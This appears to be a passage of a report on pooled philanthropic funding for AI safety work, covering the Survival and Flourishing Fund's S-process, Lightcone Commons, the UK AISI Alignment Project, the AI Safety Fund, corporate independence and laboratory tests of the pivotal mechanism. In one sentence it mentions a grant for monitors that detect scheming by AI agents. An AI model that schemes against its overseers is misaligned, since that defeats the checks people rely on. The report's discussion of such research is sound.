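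In reality the synthetic mean directs much less. Its share of the recommended money was 9% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Suppose it gets $0.2 million of the $1.4 million and spends it on evaluations, which leaves R and S with $0.6 million each. Because evaluations already have $0.2 million, the software spends all of R's and S's money on their favourites. Evaluations end up with $0.2 million, as before, because the synthetic mean has displaced the recommenders' contributions. Evaluations would gain only if the synthetic mean spent more on them than the recommenders would have given.

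The synthetic mean can still matter for a project that no single recommender would fund much. The clearest example in 2025 was FAR AI, which received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the synthetic mean. The main track gave it $63,000, the freedom track $10,000 and the fairness track $170,000. FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism together received 42% of the synthetic mean's grants by value. However, broad approval may not be the whole explanation, because FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI had both asked for matching pledges at the lowest rate, which raised their curves.

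The averages also depend on what the recommenders' numbers mean. If R multiplies all her values by ten, her own grants don't change, because the software only compares her values with each other. But averaging her values with other people's requires a common scale. Mowshowitz thought in 2021 that honest estimates of different projects' effects should differ by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered numbers like that. The recommenders mostly ranked the projects and then chose values to fit the ranking. An average of these values reflects how highly people ranked a project, but is a poor guide to how much good they expected from it.

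### Separate tracks for fairness and freedom

Also in 2024, the fund added two specialised tracks to its main one, one for fairness and one for freedom. It calls a society fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. Each specialised track has three recommenders who particularly care about its value, and the main track has six with a broader remit.

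The fund separates the values because it thinks today's left tends to champion some and the right others, so a panel that seeks agreement between the two sides may neglect both sets of values, even if everyone would benefit from them. Giving each value its own recommenders and money lets its strong supporters fund it without the other side's permission, which extends the S-process's preference for enthusiasm over consensus to groups.

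The tracks roughly match the worries of donors A, B and C in this report's example, which are catastrophe, discrimination and abuse of power respectively. Recommenders in every track can fund any eligible application, so in principle an evaluation team can receive money from all three tracks.

Some organisations receive money from more than one track. In 2025, METR received $192,000 from the main track, $265,000 from the freedom track, $15,000 from the fairness track and $76,000 from the synthetic mean. In 2024, it received $166,000 from the main track, $2,000 from the freedom track and nothing from the fairness track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Decode Research, which makes interpretability tools, received $86,000 from the main track and $47,000 from the synthetic mean in 2024, but nothing from either specialised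 track.

### How much the tracks overlap

The published tables show which tracks paid for each project.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects listed | 80 | 88 |
| Money from all three tracks | 3 | 9 |
| Money from both the main and freedom tracks | 21 | 46 |
| Money from the fairness track | 14 | 21 |
| Money from the fairness track and at least one other track | 5 | 18 |

Three projects had support from every track in 2024: FAR AI, the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In 2025 there were nine: METR, FAR AI, Tarbell, the Oxford China Policy Lab, CivAI, Forethought Research, the Mindstream Project, the Secure AI Project and a University of Toronto group that works on language models. These nine got $4.3 million in total, or 12% of the money recommended.

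The tracks often gave the same project very different amounts. CivAI received $391,000 from the freedom track and $5,000 from the fairness track. In 2024, Tarbell received $507,000 from the main track, $3,000 from the freedom track and $4,000 from the fairness track. No project received at least $25,000 from each track in 2024, and only the Oxford China Policy Lab and Tarbell did in 2025.

These figures may understate how far the recommenders agreed. A zero means that a track paid nothing, but its recommenders may still have valued the project. If the main track had already given Decode Research $86,000, a fairness recommender who liked the project might have thought that her next dollar would do more elsewhere. Another recommender might never have looked at the project closely. Mowshowitz reports that more than 200 applications reached the recommenders in 2026 after the preliminary review,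 and that the fund expects each recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. He spent more time than that and still felt short of it.

It is also unclear how well the tracks represent different values. The fund estimated that freedom-track recommenders would direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main track's $14.97 million. Fairness-track recommenders directed $1.8 million, just below the fund's estimate of $2 million to $4 million for that track. Applications that targeted freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.8 million from all sources, so the freedom recommenders must have sent at least $2.2 million to applications that didn't target freedom.

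The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that recommenders crossed track boundaries substantially, which made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the freedom track, although its warnings about human extinction would seem to fit the main track. It is therefore unclear why the freedom track gave METR more than the main track did. The freedom track's recommenders may see evaluations as a defence against abuse of power, or they may simply fear extinction too.

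Overlap rose between the two years, but this doesn't establish that people with different values came to want the same things, because the recommenders and applicants had changed and there was much more money in 2025. How the money was divided between tracks also depended on how much Tallinn trusted each recommender. The published tables don't separate his judgement from theirs, so it's impossible to tell from them whether the fairness track directed so little because its recommenders saw few good projects or because he gave them a small share.

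The main limit of this evidence is that Tallinn was the only funder in both years. The recommenders disagreed about how to spend his money, but none of them had to spend their own on a project that someone else might have funded. The 2021 rounds had more than one funder, although Tallinn was the largest, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund still referred to funders in the plural for the second half of 2023. The tables since 2024 therefore show that recommenders who represent different values sometimes support the same project, but funders with different values may be much less willing to share its cost.

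The 2026 round has the same single funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund scheduled the main results for September and added three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with results due by the end of November. Each smaller round has its own recommenders and considers only applications submitted to it. Therefore, unlike METR, which received money from the three tracks, a project that serves both AI safety and animal welfare can't receive money from both groups of recommenders.

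### Objecting to a grant

As with distribution rules, a recommender can't rate a harmful project lower than zero, and a zero doesn't stop others from funding it. In 2021, any recommender could keep a grant off the fund's public list, though the recipient would still get the money. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to use this power against one organisation, because people would have taken his silence for approval. The recommenders unanimously gave up the power so that the list would be complete.

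The fund now marks a grant with an asterisk if a recommender wants to disendorse it publicly, and with more than one if several do. It marked one grant in 2024, to the Charter Cities Institute, and two in 2025, to Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology. The fund recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio despite at least two disendorsements. The tables don't identify the objectors or their reasons, so other donors have to find out for themselves why a grant is controversial.

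Objections probably have more effect before the list of grants appears than after, so the three marks on 168 grants may understate how often recommenders consider each other's choices harmful. In 2021, some recommenders wanted to fund several organisations that others thought harmful, and many of these organisations got nothing because their supporters took the objections seriously. The supporters did so out of courtesy, since the rules gave the objectors little power. An ultimatum was also available for extreme cases, but nobody used it, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure it would have had any force.

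He suggested letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see, and letting each of the other recommenders decide how much weight to give them. This would distinguish useless projects from harmful ones without giving anyone a veto. However, a recommender could exaggerate a rival project's harm to try to free money for her own favourite.

### What applicants gain by asking for more

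The straight-line curve gives applicants a reason to inflate their budgets. Suppose a recommender runs out of money when a project's next dollar is worth half as much as its first. If the project can use $200,000, it gets $100,000. If it persuades her that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even if the second half of the plan is worth very little. A recommender who notices this can adjust her curve, but Mowshowitz found that such corrections clearly didn't go far enough. In 2021 he advised applicants to ask for lots of money and have a credible plan for spending it.

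The effects last beyond the round. An organisation that has promised to spend $400,000 will find it hard to raise money next year if half of it is unspent, so it hires people. For a shared good such as a maintained set of tests, this favours a team that plans to expand over one that could keep the tests running with two engineers.

Applicants can also adjust how they present themselves. They can mark an application as relevant to fairness, freedom or both without penalty, and recommenders in every track can consider it whichever they choose. In 2025, applications that targeted both received $10.7 million, compared with $3.6 million for fairness alone and $1.1 million for freedom alone. Some of these projects surely do serve both values, but the totals don't distinguish them from projects that only claimed to.

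Mowshowitz also thought that applicants did better if they were easy to understand, fit an accepted story about impact, and knew the right people. A recommender with nine minutes per application will rely on what she has already heard about a group. But recommenders who know an applicant too well have to withdraw from the decision. Others can still fund the project, but Mowshowitz believed that his own withdrawal cost Lightcone Infrastructure a fair amount of money.

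The fund's first defence against bad applications is the speculation grant. An application normally needs one to be sure of a place in the round, so at least one trusted person has to approve it before the recommenders spend time on it. The second defence is to penalise misleading claims. In 2021 one organisation based its claims of impact on an invalid calculation and didn't correct it when told. It still got a lot of money, but substantially less than it otherwise would have. Mowshowitz thought an outright lie would have counted severely against an applicant. But it is much easier to punish lies about facts than optimism about how much money a team can use.

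### What recommenders gain by leaving a project to others

In the example, R can gain by hiding her interest in evaluations. The software then spends all of her money on interpretability, while S still pays for some evaluations. Measured by her true curves, R's total rises from 5.1 to 5.2, and S's falls from 5.1 to 4.7.

R has more to gain from misreporting her preferences when she and S have the same first choice. Suppose each directs $0.5 million and both think the best project is evaluations, which can use $0.5 million. R's second choice is interpretability and S's is legal work. If both are honest, they split the cost of the evaluations and each has $0.25 million left for their second choice. If R instead ranks evaluations just below interpretability, the software spends all of her money on interpretability and all of S's on evaluations. Both of R's preferred projects then get $0.5 million,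 and legal work gets nothing. If S also misreports in this way, nobody funds the evaluations, even though both consider them best.

Mowshowitz saw the central problem of the final stage as one of who would pay when several recommenders agreed that an organisation deserved money, since whoever ranked it first would fund it and have less left for other priorities. By then the software showed recommenders a close approximation of the final grants, so they could see the effect of each change to a curve. He wrote that there were many opportunities to be strategic, but that he avoided them and believed the others did too.

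His remedy was for the fund to look at how each recommender would spend the whole budget, and to pay first for the organisations that most of them would support, before dividing the money among them. Nobody would then lose influence by supporting a popular project. The synthetic mean recommender does something similar on a small scale, but it acts at the same time as the others, so they can still leave popular projects to it.

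For now the safeguards are mostly social. Recommenders explain their views to each other and to the funder over several months. A recommender who praises a project in a meeting and then lowers the value she assigned it just before the deadline would have to explain why. The funder can give her less money to allocate and doesn't have to invite her again. In 2026 Mowshowitz still described the process as good enough for people to take part honestly, and argued that anyone who gamed it would be too obvious about it to benefit.

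That seems right for sudden changes, but less so for a recommender who enters a slightly low value at the start, which looks exactly like an honest difference of opinion. Mowshowitz can also report only the gaming he noticed. He has a stake in the method's success because he has agreed to be an evaluator on a new platform that uses it. But he has sharply criticised the process in other respects, so his good opinion of his colleagues carries some weight.

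*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by another 2026 recommender, is more critical, describing the process as slow and unpleasant for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender nonetheless guesses that the grants achieve more than half as much as a better system could with the same budget. The main complaint is wasted time rather than dishonesty, but tired recommenders with 200 applications to read are also unlikely to notice a curve that suggests misreporting.

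### Several funders in one round

When Tallinn is the only funder in a round, nobody else can pay for the grants his favourite recommenders choose. With two funders, the funders have the same problem as the recommenders. If both trust recommender R most, each would like the other to pay for the grants R recommends, so that he can keep his own money for another recommender's grants. Either funder could shift the cost of R's grants to the other by understating his trust in R.

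In July 2026 Habryka opened a version of the S-process to any number of funders. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, lists Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and two grantmaking funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, as tentative participants in the first round. Habryka expected them to give $15–25 million in total, with recommendations by 22 October 2026 and a new round every three months. The first round would therefore produce a record of what several funders do with their own money, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables do not provide.

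Funders who want the same grant split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving away in the round. Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another is giving away $1 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of $75,000.

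A funder's share of that first $100,000 doesn't rise with how much she wants the project. Unlike under Lindahl pricing, she can't lower her share by understating her interest, unless she claims to have none. But her share does depend on the budget she brings to the platform. If the funder with $3 million brought only $1 million, she would pay $50,000 instead of $75,000. She could spend the other $2 million on projects that nobody else wants, which she would have had to fund alone anyway.

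Funders can also read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. That makes the process easier to trust, but a funder could read the evaluations, wait to see which projects the others will support, and then withdraw. The platform limits this by reopening the division whenever someone changes a budget or a ranking, so that everybody can respond. The round ends only when every funder has approved the result. If the same changes keep recurring, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove someone. A funder who then fails to pay within two months can never take part again.

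The final approval mainly protects funders from having to pay for a project because another funder dropped out at the last minute, but it doesn't prevent free-riding. If one funder openly ranks evaluations low and the others choose to pay for them anyway, they will all approve the result.

Evaluators, who do the work of recommenders, receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%. If funders direct $2 million through an evaluator, she earns $40,000. This fee pays for work the platform needs, but it gives her a reason to make her whole list look attractive and no reason to advise a funder to keep the money. No funder or evaluator can block someone else's grant, so people with opposed values can use the platform if they can tolerate the other grants it helps arrange.

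### The list of further opportunities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes two simulations of what the recommenders would have done with more money, one with an extra $5 million and one with an extra $15 million. For the first $5 million, the software used Tallinn's existing curves for how much he trusted each recommender. Those curves did not extend beyond that, so the software divided the other $10 million among the recommenders in proportion to his trust in them during the round. The fund listed only suggestions of at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of what the organisation had asked for.

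| Organisation | Recommended in the round | With an extra $5m | With an extra $15m |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | not listed | $360,000 | $510,000 |

METR receives the most money of any organisation in the $15 million simulation, but most of it comes from the last $10 million. This suggests that the recommenders thought METR could use much more money, but preferred to give the first few million to other projects. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, by contrast, doesn't appear among the 2025 grants but would have received $360,000 of the next $5 million, so it seems to have narrowly missed out. The $5 million column is therefore more useful to a donor with $300,000 who shares the recommenders'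 outlook, while both columns are useful to a group of donors with $10 million.

Such a list is a good answer to the fear of displacement, at least for that year, because a donor can see where Tallinn's money stopped and roughly how much more his advisers would have given. The list is also a shared good, since the recommenders have already done the work and anybody can use it for free.

The list is less useful to a donor who wants to apply her own values, because the simulations reflect Tallinn's trust in the recommenders and the list doesn't break down the sums by track. A donor who cares mostly about discrimination can't see how the fairness recommenders alone would have allocated another $5 million, although their curves exist and the software could calculate it. The recommenders are free to publish their own curves, but the fund doesn't publish them.

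The figures also depend on when she gives. From the second half of 2022 to 2025, each of the fund's general rounds gave out more than the top of its estimated range, so Tallinn evidently spends more when he sees more good projects. If she gives METR $200,000 just before the next round, the recommenders will find METR better funded and may direct less of his money to it. The same objection applies to splitting a funding gap. Even after a round, she may want to check with METR that no other donor has already acted on the same list.

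## Joint funds with a common budget and a selection panel

Most joint funds require far less of their contributors than the S-process does. The contributors agree on what work the fund may support, and each promises a sum. A selection panel reads the applications and picks the grants. Nobody has to draw a curve or put a dollar value on a project. A board can approve the whole arrangement in one decision, which may be why governments and companies like it.

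### A scope and a sum

The contributors negotiate their shares, and no formula ties a contributor's share to what the work is worth to her. A joint fund therefore does little to reduce free-riding. In the logarithmic example, if B and C expect A to give the fund $1.8 million for evaluations, they have no more reason to give to the fund than to the evaluators directly. A joint fund does save on overheads. If three foundations would each have assessed the same 800 applications, for example, a single panel can assess them once for all three.

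A joint fund's scope can matter more for a shared good than the amounts donors contribute. Suppose donor A would pay for evaluations or biosecurity research, B for evaluations or lawsuits over biased lending, and C for evaluations or investigative journalism. If they limit the fund to work that all three accept, every dollar goes to evaluations. A distribution rule could achieve the same result, but each donor would first have to report her preferences. A donor can still misreport her preferences while negotiating the scope, for example by claiming that her trustees would never allow legal work, which the others can't easily check.

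A joint fund can also change its scope after people have donated. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with one that focuses on AI. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund will for now support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it involves AI, so donors who want to support biosecurity research that doesn't involve AI will have to give elsewhere.

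When a fund has a wider scope, contributors have reason to steer the panel. They can earmark money, which means giving it on condition that it goes to a particular kind of work. Suppose A gives a fund $1.6 million, B $0.8 million and C $0.6 million, and the panel would spend $2.0 million on evaluations and $1.0 million on interpretability. If A, who prefers interpretability, earmarks $0.8 million for it, nothing changes, because the panel can count her money towards the $1.0 million it already meant to spend. If she earmarks all $1.6 million, interpretability gets $1.6 million and evaluations get $1.4 million. An earmark changes the allocation only if it exceeds what the panel would have spent on that work without it. If all the contributors earmark their money for their own favourites, none is left for the project they share.

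A can get the same result by threatening to leave. Without her, the fund has $1.4 million. B and C, who want evaluations, are no worse off accepting any split that gives evaluations at least that much, so she can push interpretability's share up to $1.6 million, her whole contribution. The threat is credible because she could spend the money on interpretability herself. She may not even need to make it, since the panel might defer to her in the hope that she will contribute to a second round.

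### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its early partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and two British public research funders. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funders joined later. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new total at £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the money added after the launch. UK AISI's announcement doesn't itemise the other contributions.

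Some partners contribute in kind. At the launch, the UK government invited partners to provide research grants, cloud computing or venture funding for start-ups. Credits probably cost a cloud company less than their list price, so giving £1 million of credits may be a smaller sacrifice than giving £1 million in cash.

The scope is narrower than AI safety as a whole. A project has to address one of two questions set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Donor A could accept that scope, but Donor B would get little from it because a test for biased lending addresses neither question.

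Applicants to the Alignment Project first send a short expression of interest. UK AISI's research sponsors judge it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity, and a project must pass on all five (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). The sponsors then spend three or four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. They take no part in the final assessment, to avoid favouring applicants they have coached. A separate panel reviews the full applications and a selection board decides. In the first round, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and awarded 60 grants.

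Under the rules in UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI doesn't publicly explain how it combines these scores with the panel's, or whether a funder can withhold its money from a project the panel likes.

Other terms suggest that funders keep some control over their own money. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, only certain funders accept for-profit applicants, which may receive investment in exchange for equity and which face additional terms from the partners. Funders other than the British government may issue their own grant agreements, and limits on publication vary with the source of the money. The Alignment Project therefore looks more like a shared application process followed by coordinated grants than a single fund. A contributor who can choose among the approved projects can, like a recommender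 in the S-process, leave the popular ones for others to fund.

A grant does not guarantee a public good. Recipients of Alignment Project grants own what they develop, and the project gets a royalty-free licence to use it. UK AISI accepts software as a deliverable, but a donor who wants anyone to be able to run the resulting tests would have to check that the team intends to release them.

In its announcement, UK AISI describes three of the 60 projects, and none of the three is an evaluation suite. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, a purpose close to that of an interpretability tool. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design to the control of AI systems,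 and a Stanford team is trying to make the results of training easier to predict.

Bengio is also one of the UK AISI advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus. This role is different from picking grants, and UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. Still, a contributor might reasonably ask how the selection board handled the overlap.

The grants are better suited to building a tool than maintaining one. Projects usually last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if UK AISI funds them directly, and the grants can't pay for equipment intended mainly for use after the project ends. Applicants may bring in other funders if they declare them, so a donor could pay for maintenance separately.

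The fund's future is uncertain too. When UK AISI announced the grants, it planned to open applications for another round in the summer of 2026. By August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it had closed applications and considered a similar programme unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. A research team that had counted on a second round would have had to find another funder.

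### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is smaller, but its scope is closer to what A, B and C want. It dates from October 2023 and has over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from four philanthropic partners: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* does not break down the total by contributor. It lists enabling standardised third-party evaluations as one of the fund's aims.

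In December 2025 the Forum announced a second set of grants, worth more than $5 million, to 11 organisations. At least five of the grants are for benchmarks or evaluations. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents. Interpretability does not appear in any of the project titles.

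The AI Safety Fund's decision rule isn't public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions over 100 proposals and a "rigorous review process", but doesn't name the reviewers or explain what part the contributors played.

At first the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the fund independently, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Forum has run the fund directly since then. An association founded by AI developers now manages grants for testing AI developers' products, so who chooses the grants matters more than it used to. According to the Forum, the requests for proposals went out in late 2024, before the change, and the grants were announced six months after it, so outsiders can't tell from those dates whether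 Meridian or the Forum chose them. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

### Coefficient Giving's multi-donor funds

At Coefficient Giving, the organisation's own programme officers choose the grants, rather than an outside panel. When it dropped the name Open Philanthropy in November 2025, it turned its programmes into funds that other large donors could join. Donors choose a fund and how much to put in. Where results are hard to measure, as with catastrophic risks, programme officers rely on qualitative comparisons and on ranking the grants against each other, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). It doesn't describe a formula for turning the rankings into grant amounts.

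The model for these funds is the Lead Exposure Action Fund, for which twelve partners committed over $125 million from 2024. Philanthropists had previously spent only $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning. One of the partners had independently decided to work on lead before suggesting a pooled fund. That donor and Coefficient Giving already agreed on the problem, and they could check progress by measuring the lead in people's blood. Donors who want AI evaluations for three different reasons have neither that agreement nor a comparable way to measure progress.

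In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, said that its AI work typically meant advising donors on their own gifts instead of creating central funds. This was partly because policy groups benefit from identifiable donors who suit their politics, and a conservative donor's money is no longer recognisable as such once it has passed through a joint fund. The following month, it nevertheless turned its AI programme into the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The fund covers technical safety, governance and building up the field, according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. Donors who want to make individual decisions can still ask for a custom list of grants.

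The announcement gives totals for the pooled lead and economic growth funds, but not for the AI fund. It doesn't name most of the donors other than Good Ventures. The known grants for evaluations and interpretability date from before the change. Open Philanthropy supported Cybench, a Stanford benchmark that developers and government institutes use to test models for cybersecurity risks before release, and LAB-Bench, which serves the same purpose for biological risks. It also recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to fund interpretability research, mentoring and open-source course materials, according to its *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*.

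Choosing a fund is a way of earmarking a gift, and it can fail as other earmarks do. A $10 million gift to the AI fund may only displace money that Good Ventures then moves to another fund. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a Coefficient Giving post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some reassurance. It says Coefficient Giving accepts that donors' choices may lead to a different division between funds from the one it considers best. If Good Ventures offset every outside gift, those choices would not change the division. But the post only expresses an attitude, and a donor with $10 million might want a written commitment.

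### Company money and independence

AI developers are among the main beneficiaries of good evaluations. A test that outsiders trust can reassure customers and governments, and it may reveal a fault before it causes a scandal. The UK government presented alignment research partly as a way to remove a barrier to AI adoption, namely lack of trust. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. If companies gave nothing, they would be free-riding on the philanthropists.

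The objection is that evaluators may go easy on a company that pays them. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees and the Center for AI Safety's warning about Anthropic both reflect this worry.

Joint funds try to put some distance between a corporate donor and the grantees. For OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, for example, Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the money, a government body runs the selection, and experts had already reviewed the proposals when OpenAI announced its contribution. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the process and only increases the number of vetted projects that get funded. This is stricter than UK AISI's rules, which let each funder apply its own criteria.

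These safeguards address the choice of grants but not self-censorship by grantees. The 60 grants average about £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million, a fifth of the fund, pays for roughly 12 of them. Without that money, the 12 or so lowest-ranked projects would not have been funded. If grantees don't know which projects those were, every team that suspects it only just got in has a reason not to annoy OpenAI before the next round.

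A government that runs such a fund may become dependent on its donors too. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the two companies' pledges under a headline that mentioned questions over digital sovereignty. UK AISI tests these companies' models and now relies on OpenAI for a fifth of the funding for its best-known grant programme.

But for company money, the alternative to a joint fund is often worse. OpenAI also pays outside researchers directly through a fellowship, which doesn't require it to share control with anyone. The fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides stipends, computing resources and mentoring by OpenAI staff. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the company announced it hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams.

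Independence matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Other researchers can check whether a new training method does what its inventors claim, whoever paid for it. Readers have to place more trust in a report on whether a particular company's model is dangerous, because few outsiders have the access needed to repeat the tests. By that standard, the fund that needs stronger safeguards has the weaker ones. The AI Safety Fund, which supports many evaluations, has lost its outside administrator, while the Alignment Project, which mainly supports research, has a government body between the companies and the grantees.

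### When the developer pays for its own evaluation

A developer can also pay for tests of its own models without going through a fund. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Illinois will require developers to undergo audits from 2028.

If each developer pays for its own audits, donors don't have to negotiate how much each of them contributes. The budget also grows with the number of models. A legal duty to pay is better than a promise because a company bound by law can't avoid the cost by waiting for its rivals to pay.

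However, the threat to independence is greater than in a joint fund. A company that chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one and replace any whose findings it dislikes. Embedded evaluators may see much more than outsiders do, but they work on the company's premises and may need its permission to publish. One remedy would be for all developers to pay into a common pool and for somebody else to assign the auditors. This would be a joint fund with compulsory contributions and no right to leave.

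Paying for audits wouldn't necessarily produce the $3.0 million evaluation suite. Suppose five developers would each save $0.8 million on audits if a public suite existed. Together they would save $4.0 million, but none would buy the suite alone, so they have the same problem as the donors. An auditing firm might build a suite and recover the cost through its fees, but it would then have good reason to keep the suite private, and its competitors would build their own. Five firms would spend $15 million on five private suites, and donor C's outsiders still couldn't test a developer's claims without asking permission.

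| Work | Likely to be covered by developers' payments? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running required tests on a new model | Yes | The developer needs the result and nobody else has to share the cost |
| Secure access for evaluators | Yes | The developer controls the model |
| A public evaluation suite and its upkeep | Only in part | Rival developers and auditors would benefit for free |
| Early interpretability research | Only in part | A developer will pay for what helps its own models, but may not publish it |
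| Tests for harms outside the audit's terms | No | Neither the developer nor the auditor has to look for them |
| Checks on the auditors | No | The auditor's client has little reason to question a favourable report |

Donor B should therefore find out what an audit has to cover before she relies on it, because an audit that concentrates on catastrophic risks would leave her to fund the work on discrimination. Once developers have to pay for routine safety tests, a grant from Donor A for the same tests may only save them money. Her money would add more if it went to the public test suite, which every auditor could then use.

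## What donors and evaluators report when asked

Under some of the rules in earlier sections, a donor does best by reporting honestly, at least when she acts alone. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people report honestly under such rules. They assign each volunteer a value for an imaginary project and pay her according to the result, so they know when a report is false.

### Laboratory tests of the pivotal mechanism

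The pivotal mechanism charges a person extra only when her report changes the decision. *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, 2000) tested it on groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only her own value. The experimenters explained the rule, but fewer than 10% of the reports were truthful. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011) reports that people did not become more honest with practice either. Attiyeh and colleagues had not expected so little truth-telling, and they left the reason open. They concluded that the mechanism did not deserve "further practical consideration", which *セキュア遂行* ("secure implementation"; Saijo and Yamato, 2007) quotes as typical of the pessimism at the time.

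Mori and Kawagoe (2001) thought that people could not see why honesty was best, because in any given situation some false reports do just as well as the true one. In the $3.0 million example, if B and C are honest, every report from A above $1.2 million gives her the same result. She can see that honesty is best only by working through all the other reports B and C might make. Mori and Kawagoe therefore gave participants a table of what they would earn in each case. According to *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018), truthful reports rose from 16% with the rule alone to 47% with the rule and the table.

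In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) showed people only the table, without the rule. They ran four sessions of 20 people, two in Tokyo in 1998 and two at Purdue University in 2003. In the two sessions that used the pivotal mechanism, one member of each pair would lose 6 if the project went ahead and the other would gain 8, so the project would leave the pair better off overall. Each person picked one of 25 numbered options in each of eight or ten rounds, with a new partner every round. Both partners chose truthfully in 90 of 180 pairings.

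The other two sessions used a rule under which every false report is costly. Two people choose the size of a project. One likes 12 units best and the other 17, and each loses the square of the distance between her ideal and the actual size. Each reports an ideal, the rule picks the average of the two reports, and each person pays the square of the distance between that average and her partner's report. Suppose a participant overstates her ideal by x, and her partner's report is y above her true ideal. She then loses

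((x + y)/2)² + ((x − y)/2)² = (x² + y²)/2.

She can't change y, so the lie costs her x²/2 whatever her partner does. Both partners were honest in 146 of 180 pairings.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues, pivotal | Rule | Under 10% of reports |
| Mori and Kawagoe, pivotal | Rule | 16% of reports |
| Mori and Kawagoe, pivotal | Rule and payoff table | 47% of reports |
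| Cason and colleagues, pivotal | Payoff table | 50% of pairs |
| Cason and colleagues, costly lies | Payoff table | 81% of pairs |

The last two rows count pairs, so they are not comparable with the others. If partners chose independently, 50% of pairs would mean that about 71% of individual choices were truthful, and 81% of pairs would mean about 90%.

Cason and colleagues call the second rule secure, meaning that every Nash equilibrium leads to the outcome that honesty would produce. The pivotal mechanism is not secure. In their version, 327 of the 625 possible pairs of choices were equilibria, and in 165 of those the partners turned down a project worth funding. People rarely ended up in these bad equilibria, though. At least one partner chose untruthfully in 90 of the 180 pairings, but 60 of those 90 were equilibria that still funded the project. The project failed in the other 30, so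 the mechanism made the right decision in 150 of the 180 pairings.

Donors can't simply switch to a secure rule for the all-or-nothing suite. Saijo and Yamato report a proof that when people can have any values and the project comes in a limited number of sizes, no rule is both secure and always efficient. The rule in the experiment worked because the size could vary and each person had one ideal size.

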